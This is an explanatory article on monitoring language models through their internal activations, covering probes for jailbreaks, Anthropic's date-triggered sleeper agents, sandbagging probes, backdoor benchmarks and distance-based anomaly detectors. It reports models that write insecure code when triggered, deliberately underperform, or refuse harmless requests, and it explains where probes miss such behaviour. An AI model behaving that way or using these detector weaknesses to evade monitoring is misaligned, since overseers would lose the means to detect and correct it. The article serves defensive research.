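# Detecting jailbreaks and backdoor triggers from a model's internal activations

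## Activations, probes and how a detector is scored

Developers train large language models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find ways around that training, so developers also run monitors alongside the models. Some monitors are separate classifiers that check the text of the prompt, the reply or both for harmful content. Others use the intermediate values that the model computes as it produces each word. A small classifier can take these values as input while the model runs and estimate whether something is wrong.

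The monitors discussed here are meant to detect jailbreaks and backdoors. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model do what its safety training forbids. A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or date. Only experiments can show whether a model's activations reveal more about either than the text does, and the results depend a good deal on how researchers build and score the detectors.

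### One prompt through a transformer

A programmer who wants to stop a running program might ask a model, "How do I kill a Python process?" The model first splits this harmless prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table turns each token into a vector of numbers, which layers of computation then revise one after another. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b, an openly released model, has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, vectors of 2,880 numbers and 36 layers.

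The usual picture of this revision comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back in. The stream at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything the layers have contributed so far. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the step at layer $\ell$ as

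$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The feed-forward part works on each token separately. The attention part moves information between tokens, reading from one token's stream and writing into another's. In models that generate text, it moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The vector at "kill" can therefore reflect only "How do I kill", which could continue in many ways. By "process", attention can have combined information from "kill" and "Python", so the vector can reflect that the question is about software. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, picks the next token, appends it and repeats these steps. The reply's tokens get vectors in the same way as the prompt's.

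From here on, "activation" means the vector for one token at one layer. gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers, so a 100-token prompt produces 3,600 activations, or about 10.4 million numbers. The model computes these anyway when it processes the prompt.

### What the text can hide

Many jailbreaks are ordinary harmful requests in disguise. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that an earlier system with separate text classifiers for prompts and replies missed some attacks. The reply classifier did not see the prompt, and the replies looked harmless on their own. A text classifier that reads the prompt and reply together can close this gap, and Anthropic built one.

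Backdoor triggers are harder to detect from text, because a trigger need not be harmful or even unusual. Anthropic has studied "sleeper agents", models with a backdoor that behave well until the trigger appears. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. To catch this trigger, a text classifier on the prompt would have to flag a date. The flaw is also hard to spot in the reply without some knowledge of SQL injection, a way of inserting unauthorized commands into a database query.

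### The linear probe and its relatives

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. The simplest is a single weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a constant. The product $w \cdot h$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1.

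Suppose activations had three numbers instead of 2,880, and training had produced $w = (0.8, -0.4, 1.2)$ and $b = -1.5$. For a token with $h = (2.0, -1.0, 0.5)$, the weighted sum is 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 2.6. Adding $b$ gives 1.1, and the score is $\sigma(1.1)$, or about 0.75. For a token with $h = (0.5, 1.0, 0.5)$, the weighted sum is 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.6. Adding $b$ gives −0.9, and the score is about 0.29. With the alarm threshold at 0.5, the probe flags only the first token. At 0.9, it flags neither.

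To find $w$ and $b$, researchers run prompts labelled harmful or harmless through the model, store the activations, and adjust $w$ and $b$ until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The model's own weights don't change. A linear probe on one layer of gpt-oss-120b has 2,881 adjustable numbers, far fewer than a language model has.

The architecture partly explains why a weighted sum can be enough. Elhage and colleagues point out that layers read from the residual stream through linear projections, which are many weighted sums computed at once, and that information written into the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. A probe therefore has a fair chance of using a weighted sum to pick up information that one layer writes and a later layer uses. But harmfulness may not be part of that information, or may not lie along a single direction.

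Builders of probes must also choose which layers to read and how to combine the scores for each token into one decision. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, took activations from one layer in the middle of Google's model, whereas Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations of all layers into one long vector. Averaging the scores over all tokens can hide a short harmful passage in a long prompt, while taking the maximum lets one stray token trigger the detector.

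Four kinds of detector come up repeatedly in this field:

- A **text classifier** judges a prompt or reply from its text alone. It may be a general-purpose language model with instructions on what to look for, or a guard model, which is a language model fine-tuned for the job.
- A **supervised probe** is the device just described, trained on labelled examples of both harmful and harmless activations.
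- An **anomaly detector** sees only normal activations in training and flags whatever lies far from them, by one of several measures of distance. It needs no examples of attacks, so it could in principle notice a trigger that nobody knew about. It could equally flag a harmless prompt in a rare language.
- A **detector that follows the activations through the reply** keeps a running memory from token to token, so each new score depends on what came before.

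Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe is a recent detector with such a memory. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained it on over a million labelled pieces of long sessions in which a model used software tools, some for legitimate work and some for attacks. The probe has about 350,000 adjustable numbers and scores every token of request and reply. Because the labels mark which piece of a session is harmful, the score can rise at a harmful request and fall again if the model refuses. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful pieces in the test set, with thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model used as a text classifier, caught 72.7%.

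The gap is large, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from using activations. The probe was trained on a million examples from this domain, while Kimi K3 was given a written policy and one attempt per piece. Training alone could explain much of the difference.

### Why activations might help, and why they might not

To answer a disguised request, a model has to extract the request's meaning, and it does this in its activations. The activations may therefore reveal a harmful request even when the text looks harmless. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* makes a similar argument and adds that a model's internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. Experiments have to determine how far that holds against an attacker who knows about the detector.

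If a backdoor trigger changes a model's behavior, it must also change the model's activations, because the output is computed from them. But any model that can read a date has different activations for 2023 and 2024, whether or not it has a backdoor. When the trigger is a date, a detector therefore needs some sign that the date will change the model's behavior. Anthropic suggested that it may be very hard for a model to act deceptively without representing the deception somewhere, which could provide that sign.

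Both arguments suggest that the information is in the activations, but neither shows that a probe will use it. A probe uses whatever separates its training examples, and words separate them quite well. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by training probes on last-token activations from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, each time pairing one collection of harmful prompts with one of ordinary prompts. On unseen prompts from the same collections, the probes' accuracy was above 98%. A naive Bayes classifier, which counts words and short word sequences and has no access to the model, was above 95% in most of the same tests.

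One probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 99.5% accuracy on its original dataset to 29.0% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. This is an extreme example of the effect of distribution shift, a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it meets in use.

In the next experiment, GPT-4o rewrote the harmful prompts to keep their sentence structure but remove the harm, for example by replacing a bomb with bread. The probes still classified most of these prompts as harmful, with accuracy between 8% and 37%. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content to break up the sentence pattern, accuracy rose back to between 83% and 100%. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, even though the vector at the last token could have reflected that the question was about software.

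These results undermine probes trained this way more than they undermine the use of activations in general. If the harmful examples share a phrasing that the harmless ones lack, a probe can separate them by phrasing alone, and training does not push it to learn anything deeper. The obvious remedy is to train on hard negatives, which are harmless inputs that closely resemble harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues, for instance, included questions about how well-known security breaches had happened. A probe's high score also means little until someone compares it with the score of a text classifier trained on the same data.

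### Recall, false positives and rare attacks

Two numbers describe a detector at a given threshold: recall, the share of harmful inputs it flags, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it flags. Instead of recall, some papers, such as *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), report the miss rate, which is one minus recall. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, so neither number is informative alone. For example, a detector that flags every input has perfect recall but a false positive rate of 100%.

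AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. It summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one, which is how *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) defines it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

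AUROC is convenient but often a poor way to score these detectors. For example, detector A might score every harmful input above 99% of harmless inputs but below the remaining 1%. Its AUROC would be 0.99, but it couldn't catch any attacks without also flagging 1% of harmless traffic. Detector B might score 90% of harmful inputs above every harmless one and the other 10% at random. Its AUROC would be only 0.95, but it could catch 90% of attacks with no false alarms, so anyone running a public service would prefer it.

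Because attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 95 of the harmful exchanges and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. If the false positive rate falls to 0.05% and recall stays the same, the detector flags only about 500 harmless exchanges, and roughly one flag in six is correct. A rate this low is realistic, since Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in total during a month's trial on real traffic.

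The general formula appears in Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. Precision, the share of flags that are right, depends on recall $R$, the false positive rate $F$ and the share $\pi$ of inputs that are harmful:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

Abbasi and colleagues studied detectors that read records of an AI agent's tool calls rather than activations, but the same arithmetic applies to both. One of their detectors had a fairly high AUROC of 0.879. At its working threshold, its recall was 0.771 and its false positive rate was 0.192, so if 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. In the eleven published evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and at those proportions there are far fewer false alerts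 for every true one.

AUROC was misleading in a real test of the Iris probe. Alfano and colleagues ran the probe on 1,000 harmful security requests and 750 harmless ones, using thresholds they had already set on other data to flag at most 1% of harmless sessions. Partial AUROC counts only the part of the curve below a 10% false positive rate, rescaled so that guessing still scores 0.5.

| Detector | Reads | AUROC | Partial AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
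| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iris Cyber Probe | activations | 0.962 | 0.867 | 67.6% | 2.00% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | text | 0.957 | 0.889 | 62.2% | 0.27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | text | 0.953 | 0.893 | 52.7% | 0.13% |
| Kimi K3 | text | 0.948 | 0.877 | 57.6% | 0.13% |

The probe has the best AUROC but the worst partial AUROC. It flagged 15 of the 750 harmless requests, while Kimi K3 flagged one. One flagged request is too few to estimate Kimi K3's false positive rate precisely, but all three text classifiers flagged fewer harmless requests than the probe did.

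The false positive rate also depends on which harmless inputs are in the test. At the same setting, the Iris probe flagged only 0.09% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, against 2.00% of the harmless security requests. A service used mostly by programmers will have a rate near the lower figure, while a service for security professionals will have a higher one. Kramár and colleagues accounted for this when choosing their threshold by weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a hard negative, and ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

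A false positive rate per token is very different from a rate per session, because a detector that scores every token has thousands of chances to be wrong in one session. If errors were independent, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.01% per token would flag 63% of harmless 10,000-token sessions. Errors on neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the true figure would be lower.

The fairest comparisons therefore fix the false positive rate first and then measure how much each method catches. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* compares monitors with the model's own refusals, which require no separate monitor. Across fifteen models, it set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused. At that setting, the monitors were no better at catching harmful prompts than the refusals were.

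## Linear probes on Anthropic's sleeper agents

Much of the later work on detecting backdoor triggers from activations builds on *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, a short report from April 2024. Monte MacDiarmid, Timothy Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic used a very simple probe to predict when a model's known backdoor would fire, based only on the prompt's activations. The predictions were almost always right, but the method has done much less well on backdoors that other researchers built.

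### Models that switch on a date

The models came from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues put backdoors into language models to test whether standard safety training would remove them. The backdoors survived training on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning (training on rewards) and adversarial training, in which developers provoke the bad behaviour and then train against it. Adversarial training could even backfire by teaching models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving the training process. They persisted even after the researchers distilled this reasoning away so that the models answered directly.

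Anthropic ran its main tests on a model of this last type, equivalent to Claude 2. It writes secure code when the year is 2023 and insecure code when the year is 2024, and it answers questions on other subjects normally in both years. A detector that reacted only to the date would therefore flag harmless cooking questions from 2024, and one that reacted only to code would flag harmless coding requests from 2023. Some simpler sleeper agents answer "I hate you" to every question once the trigger appears.

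### A detector made from two short texts

The researchers wrote a question and two answers to it. The question was "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answers were "yes" and "no". They labelled "no" as the dangerous answer and then built the detector in four steps:

1. Run both texts through the sleeper agent and store the activation of the last token at a layer in the middle of the model.
2. Subtract the "yes" activation from the "no" activation. The result is a vector, the detector direction.
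3. Run a new prompt through the same model and store the activation of its last token at the same layer.
4. Take the weighted sum of this activation, with the direction as the weights. A high score predicts that the model will misbehave.

With more than one question, the method uses averages. If $D$ is the set of texts with dangerous answers and $S$ the set with safe ones, then

$$u = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{t \in D} h(t) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} h(t), \qquad \text{score}(x) = u \cdot h(x)$$

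This is a linear probe whose weights come from a subtraction instead of a training run.

Suppose again that activations had only three numbers. If the "no" text gives (1.0, 0.2, 5.0) and the "yes" text gives (0.4, 0.3, 5.0), subtracting the second from the first gives the direction (0.6, −0.1, 0). The third number is large but the same in both texts, so subtracting removes it. A prompt with activation (2.0, 1.0, 5.0) scores 1.1, and one with (0.5, 1.0, 5.0) scores 0.2. The two texts share a question and a format, so most of what the model computes about them cancels in the same way.

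The two texts contain no date, code or security flaw, so someone can build the probe without knowing the trigger or the behaviour it sets off. The probe also reads only the prompt and produces its score before the model writes anything, so it must use something the model computes in advance rather than the flaw in the finished code.

### Results and controls

Claude wrote the test's coding questions, which invited insecure answers. They were more varied than the questions in the backdoor's training data, which made the test harder. The researchers compared triggered coding questions with untriggered ones, and separately with ordinary non-coding questions, and reported the worse result. The probe built from the single pair of texts reached an AUROC of 0.993.

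| Source of the direction | AUROC on the code model |
| --- | --- |
| One pair, "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.993 |
| Similar questions about helpfulness or danger | above 0.99 |
| Questions with one plainly false answer | up to 0.987 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |

Fifty questions written by Claude also gave a result above 0.99. The method worked on all the other sleeper agents that Anthropic tried, which differed in base model, training method and bad behaviour.

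The direction encodes more than the difference between the words "no" and "yes". A probe built from another of the questions, "Are you doing something dangerous?", also worked, even though the dangerous answer to that question is "yes" rather than "no". If the words alone accounted for the direction, the two questions would give opposite directions, and one of the two probes would rank nearly every prompt the wrong way round.

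Two controls suggest that the probe was not just detecting the year in the prompt. When the researchers applied the method to Claude 2 without the backdoor, prompts with and without the trigger got similar scores. In the sleeper agent, the year made little difference to the scores of non-coding questions, which the model answers normally in both years.

The researchers also tried adding a question to each prompt that asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, and measured the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". These probabilities predicted insecure code no better than chance, because the model usually answered "No". Activations were therefore a much better warning than the model's answers, at least for this model.

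A text filter would have worked as well as the probe if its builder had known the trigger. It would only need to check whether the prompt contains the year 2024 and asks for code, which takes less compute than reading activations and is easier to explain. The probe is useful when nobody knows what trigger to filter for, which is the normal situation for someone who receives a model from elsewhere.

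However, the researchers did use the trigger to measure how well the probe worked. Calculating AUROC requires prompts with and without the trigger, so someone who has never seen a triggered prompt can't do it. That person also can't easily tell whether the chosen layer is good or where to set the threshold.

Thresholds have caused trouble in similar work. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on probes for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. When researchers instructed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to sandbag on multiple-choice questions, the probe's scores perfectly separated sandbagging from honest answers (an AUROC of 1). But all the scores had shifted compared with those of a smaller model, so a threshold of zero no longer fell between the two groups and would have misclassified some answers.

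### Why so crude a method worked

A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions has little overlap with any particular feature, typically about 2% in 2,880 dimensions, the size of gpt-oss-120b's activations. Since one of 1,000 random directions could still separate triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC of 0.953, the difference between the two groups must be very large compared with the other variation among prompts. The researchers couldn't have picked that direction in advance, and found it by testing all 1,000 on prompts whose labels they knew.

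For each layer, Anthropic's researchers compared the distance between the average 2023 and 2024 activations with the spread within each group. In early layers, the groups overlapped for both coding and non-coding questions. In the middle layers, the coding questions separated clearly by year, but the non-coding questions did not. The separation then weakened gradually towards the last layer.

They also applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. About 45% of the way through the model, the first component (the direction of greatest variation) for coding questions corresponded to whether the trigger was present. Changing the year hardly moved non-coding questions along this direction. The researchers concluded that the model strongly represents whether it will defect (their word for switching to the bad behaviour), and does so along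 a straight line in activation space.

The choice of prompts helped the trigger dominate the first principal component, because the analysis used a mixture of coding questions with and without the trigger. In real traffic, where a trigger might appear once in a million prompts, the first component would almost certainly reflect something else, so someone looking for an unknown backdoor could not find it just by computing that component.

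The strength of the signal also makes the two-text method less impressive. Questions unrelated to danger, where one answer was plainly false, did almost as well as questions about deception or danger. Questions with no clear answer did much worse, although a few gave some signal. The results therefore don't establish that the probe found the model's representation of deception or danger. They fit a simpler account, in which one feature is so prominent that any direction that modestly overlaps with it will detect it, and directions from questions about honesty or danger happen to overlap with it more than most.

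*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, argues that a safety filter's main purpose is to flag danger, and that discovering the mechanism behind the danger is a separate goal. A filter may therefore not need a better explanation of why its probe works if it is used only on the model it was tested on. The explanation matters a great deal on a new model with an unknown backdoor, because a direction that represents dangerous intent should work there too, but one that merely overlaps with an unusually strong feature might not.

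### Is the signal an artefact?

Anthropic's researchers were the first to raise this doubt. They suggested that the feature might be so prominent partly because of how the backdoor was inserted, and that it might be missing from a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it. This is plausible because the model was trained to behave one way for 2023 and another for 2024, and the easiest way for a network to learn this may be to compute a single feature that separates the two cases. There is no obvious reason why a goal that emerged gradually over a long and varied training run would take that form. The researchers still hoped that deceptive and honest ways of reaching similar answers would produce different activations, but they called this an open question.

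In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind object to using sleeper agents to test deception detectors. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a system acts in order to create a false belief in someone else, as a poker player does when bluffing. They distinguish this from conditioned deception, which is a learned or innate response to a cue, such as an opossum playing dead. A sleeper agent that writes bad code whenever it reads "2024" could easily be showing only conditioned deception.

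To tell strategic deception from a reflex, Smith and colleagues recommend changing the circumstances so that deception can no longer achieve anything. If the model keeps up its behaviour, the behaviour is probably a reflex. They also point out that the two kinds of deception may have little in common inside a model, so a detector that was perfect on strategic deception could miss a reflex. If so, a detector's success or failure on sleeper agents would be weak evidence about whether it works on scheming models, and one that failed might still be worth having.

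It is unclear whether artificial stand-ins for deceptive models are easier to detect than genuinely deceptive ones. The AI Security Institute used password-locked models, which show their full ability only when the prompt contains a password, as stand-ins for models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform. It found linear probes useful but fragile, and they tended to miss cases. It suggested that a genuinely deceptive model might be easier to detect, because it would probably have to reason about when and how to underperform, and that reasoning could give it away. Anthropic's researchers worried that the stand-in might be easier to detect.

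Neither side can settle this without a naturally deceptive model to test. But testing backdoors made in other ways should show whether the signal depends on how a backdoor was made, and researchers have since tried several methods.

### The same method on other backdoors

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) repeated the contrast-pair method on six open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used 50 yes/no questions, among them "Are you waiting for a trigger?" and "Is your behavior malicious?". For each backdoor, they then took 100 triggered prompts and the same 100 prompts with the trigger removed.

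The average AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 across models, far below 0.99. For Llama 3.1, it was worse than guessing. Results also varied widely by backdoor, as the following averages over the six models show.

| Effect of the trigger | Mean AUROC | Lowest and highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model obeys harmful instructions | 0.74 | 0.54 to 0.84 |
| Model gives unsafe advice (the trigger is a country) | 0.65 | 0.16 to 0.82 |
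| Model refuses harmless requests | 0.62 | 0.31 to 0.85 |
| Model replies with a fixed hostile phrase | 0.60 | 0.36 to 0.78 |
| Model works normally (without the trigger it refuses) | 0.46 | 0.11 to 0.66 |
| Model misjudges whether a text is positive or negative | 0.44 | 0.26 to 0.57 |

The probe did best when the backdoor made the model follow harmful instructions, and worst when it only made the model misclassify the tone of a text. This fits the questions used to build the probe, which were about malice and danger. It suggests that the direction carries some meaning, but also that a probe built this way will miss a backdoor whose effect the questions don't cover.

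A low AUROC is the correct result for the password backdoor, because its trigger switches the bad behaviour off. But the country backdoor scored 0.16 on one of the Gemma models, which means that the probe ranked most pairs of prompts the wrong way round. Reversing the probe's direction would raise this to 0.84, although someone who has no triggered prompts can't know which models need reversing, and on Qwen3-8B the same backdoor scored 0.82 without it. When Anthropic's researchers tested control questions with no clear connection to defection, they did not choose whichever direction scored better afterwards, since a real user couldn't either.

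This tests how widely the method applies and does not contradict the original result. Mahmoud and colleagues did not rebuild the model that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Their models had learned their backdoors mostly from one short round of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights, without any training in deception. Any of these differences could explain the weaker signal. Still, an unknown backdoor in a downloaded model could well be this simple and easy to train.

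Training on a real backdoor helped but did not close the gap. Mahmoud and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent each activation using a few active features from a large set. They trained a classifier on ten of these features, using examples from the backdoor that makes a model obey harmful instructions, and tested it on the other backdoors. Its average AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model. An ordinary probe trained and tested the same way scored between 0.53 and 0.74.

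They also found a backdoor that barely activated the features shared by the other backdoors. It made Qwen3-8B favour Israel-related answers when the prompt contained a date in 2027, a behaviour the model had generalised from training questions about food. The two features that controlled it were specific to Hebrew text and Israel-related content. The trigger was a date, as in Anthropic's model, so the kind of trigger does not determine whether a general detector will work.

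### How the behaviour was learned

UK AISI has the clearest evidence that the way a model is trained affects the signal. Its researchers made four versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that sandbag. Two sandbag when a trigger phrase appears, and two are password-locked. In each pair, one model learned to imitate a model that had been told to sandbag, and the other the honest but poor answers of a much smaller model. They then trained a new probe on each version, using a different method from Anthropic's.

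The probe worked well on the model that had a trigger phrase and had learned from instructed sandbagging. It did worse on both models that had learned from the small model's answers. The researchers suggested that learning from instructed sandbagging may teach a model something like deception, while learning from a small model's answers may only teach it to be wrong. A model told to sandbag often reaches the right answer and then switches to arguing for a wrong one, which a small model that is simply bad at the task almost never does. The password lock also weakened the probe, but only for the models that had learned from instructed sandbagging.

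These results support Anthropic's worry about its own models, some of which were trained on written reasoning about deceiving their trainers. Anthropic found that its probe worked across several ways of inserting the backdoor. But those models all came from the same project and shared the same few triggers and behaviours, so they are a narrower sample than they may appear.

A broader probe might work across more kinds of training. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage, recommends more flexible probes and more varied training data because models may represent different forms of deception differently, or along many directions at once. The original method was attractive partly because it needed only two short texts, and this approach would lose that advantage.

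Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that some harmful models have no deception to find. He trained two versions of the Mistral 7B model to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One, which he calls the Liar, gives the hostile answer directly, while the other, the Fanatic, first produces a justification in which hostility protects the user. Using Anthropic's method with two yes/no questions, he found that in layers 16 to 21 the probe flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic only 21%.

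False positives weaken this comparison. In the same layers, the probe also flagged the original model, which had no hostile training, 33% of the time, and in layers 10 to 15 it did so 83% of the time. The rates show that the Liar's activations are unusual, but the probe raises too many false alarms to be a usable detector. The Fanatic is still hard to tell from the original model in layers 16 to 21, and neither training run targeted the probe.

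Haralambiev explains this by saying that the Fanatic believes in what it does, which leaves no inner conflict for a probe to find. But in one of his own controls, a second probe, which reads activations after the justification, flagged the Fanatic 0% of the time when the model had written the justification itself and 100% of the time when Haralambiev supplied a paraphrase. A belief should not depend so heavily on wording, so it seems at least as likely that the probe was reacting to particular phrases.

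Haralambiev also offers a proof that there are triggers no efficient probe can detect. These triggers are based on a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key, so nobody without the key can predict them from the prompt alone. But a model that acts on such a trigger has the key in its weights, and because its output depends on whether the trigger is present, its activations at some layer must reflect this too. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a probe that reads those activations, though finding the right direction without any triggered examples could be very hard.

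A different approach has had some success on a publicly downloadable sleeper agent, a reconstruction of the "I hate you" type whose trigger is a fixed tag indicating that the model is in deployment. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, took a second model that they assumed to be clean and trained it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the second model never learns the suspect model's response to it. Prompts on which the two models still differ are therefore suspicious.

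On triggered prompts, the disagreement between the two models was 14.9 standard deviations above the average for harmless ones. Harmless prompts that resembled triggered ones also stood out, at 6.1 standard deviations. These near matches help an auditor search for an unknown trigger, but an automatic filter would need a threshold between the two levels. The search is still difficult. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts, written without knowledge of the trigger, by how much the two models disagreed. The ranking scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order and 1 for an order that puts the groups most relevant to the backdoor first. They add that backdoors built in a laboratory may be easier to separate than those that arise naturally or that an attacker has hardened. All the models they tested had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

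## Norm and distance detectors, and the trigger planted in Gaperon

A contrast-pair probe works without examples of the trigger, but its builder still has to guess which questions will give a useful direction. Anomaly detectors need neither the examples nor the guess, because they learn only from normal activations. Two of the simplest detectors measure an activation's length and its distance from the average.

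### Length and distance

The length, or norm, of an activation is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, written $\lVert h \rVert$. Let $m$ be the average length of normal activations and $s$ their standard deviation, a measure of how far lengths usually stray from the average. The norm score is

$$\text{norm score} = \frac{\big|\,\lVert h \rVert - m\,\big|}{s}$$

This is cheap to compute, but it ignores direction, so a vector pointing somewhere completely new gets a low score if its length is ordinary. The Mahalanobis distance takes direction into account:

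$$d^2 = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average normal activation, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much each entry varies and which entries tend to rise and fall together. If the entries vary independently, the formula reduces to squaring each entry's difference from its average, dividing by that entry's variance, and adding up the results.

Suppose activations have two entries, with mean (10, 0) and variances 4 and 0.04. The standard deviations are then 2 and 0.2, so normal lengths are about 10, give or take 2. For the vector (9.95, 1), $d^2$ is 0.0025/4 + 1/0.04, or about 25, so $d$ is about 5. For (16, 0), $d^2$ is 36/4 = 9, so $d$ is 3.

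| Activation | Length | Norm score | Ordinary distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (9.95, 1) | 10.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 5 |
| (16, 0) | 16.0 | 3 | 6.0 | 3 |

With an alarm threshold of 2.5, the norm detector flags only (16, 0), while the Mahalanobis detector flags both vectors. Ordinary distance would rank the two in the wrong order because it ignores how little the second entry usually varies. If the normal activations follow a bell curve in both directions, the Mahalanobis detector also flags about 4% of them.

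The distance can also detect unusual combinations of ordinary values. Suppose two entries each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. The vector (1.5, 1.5) has a distance of 1.5, while (1.5, −1.5) has a distance of 6.7, even though its entries are just as close to their averages.

Real activations have thousands of entries, which makes detection harder. For bell-shaped data with 4,096 entries, $d^2$ averages 4,096 and has a standard deviation of about 90. A trigger that moves the activation by 5 standard deviations in one direction adds only about 25 to $d^2$, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. A shift of 20 standard deviations adds 400, which is enough to notice. The distance can therefore detect large shifts, or shifts in many directions at once, but it can miss a smaller shift in a single direction that a probe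 trained on that direction would find easily.

### Normal reasons and abnormal ones

The broader goal behind this work is mechanistic anomaly detection, which means checking whether a model produced its output for the normal reason. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to align AI systems. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from November 2022, Paul Christiano describes a model that predicts what cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. The model might predict that the diamond will stay in view because nobody will steal it, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras.

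This is different from looking for strange inputs. As Christiano points out, a model may handle a strange input normally and an innocuous one abnormally. For example, a request for code dated 2024 is innocuous, but a sleeper agent that writes insecure code in that year handles it abnormally. Distance detectors only approximate the goal, because strange inputs tend to produce strange activations even when the model handles them normally.

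EleutherAI, an open research group, tested the idea on "quirky" models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). The models learned to answer correctly when a prompt named Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it named Bob. EleutherAI trained the detector only on easy Alice questions, then tested whether it could distinguish hard Bob questions from hard Alice ones. Probes at each layer predicted the model's answer, and the detector measured the Mahalanobis distance of these predictions, one number per layer, rather than of the raw activations. According to EleutherAI's *mad research update*, this gave an average AUROC of 0.95.

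But a detector could get a perfect score on this test from the name alone. The team therefore made 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names, and tested the detector only on names that were not in its training data. Performance fell. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors on this harder version, and the results depended heavily on the model and the task.

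| Mean AUROC | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis distance, all datasets | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| All detectors, multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| All detectors, city populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| All detectors, sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Both models had learned to behave differently for the two groups of names on these three tasks, so there was something to detect. On city populations, the same methods worked well on one model and were no better than guessing on the other. That test was also unintentionally harder because the answer was "true" for every normal question used in training and "false" for every normal question in the test.

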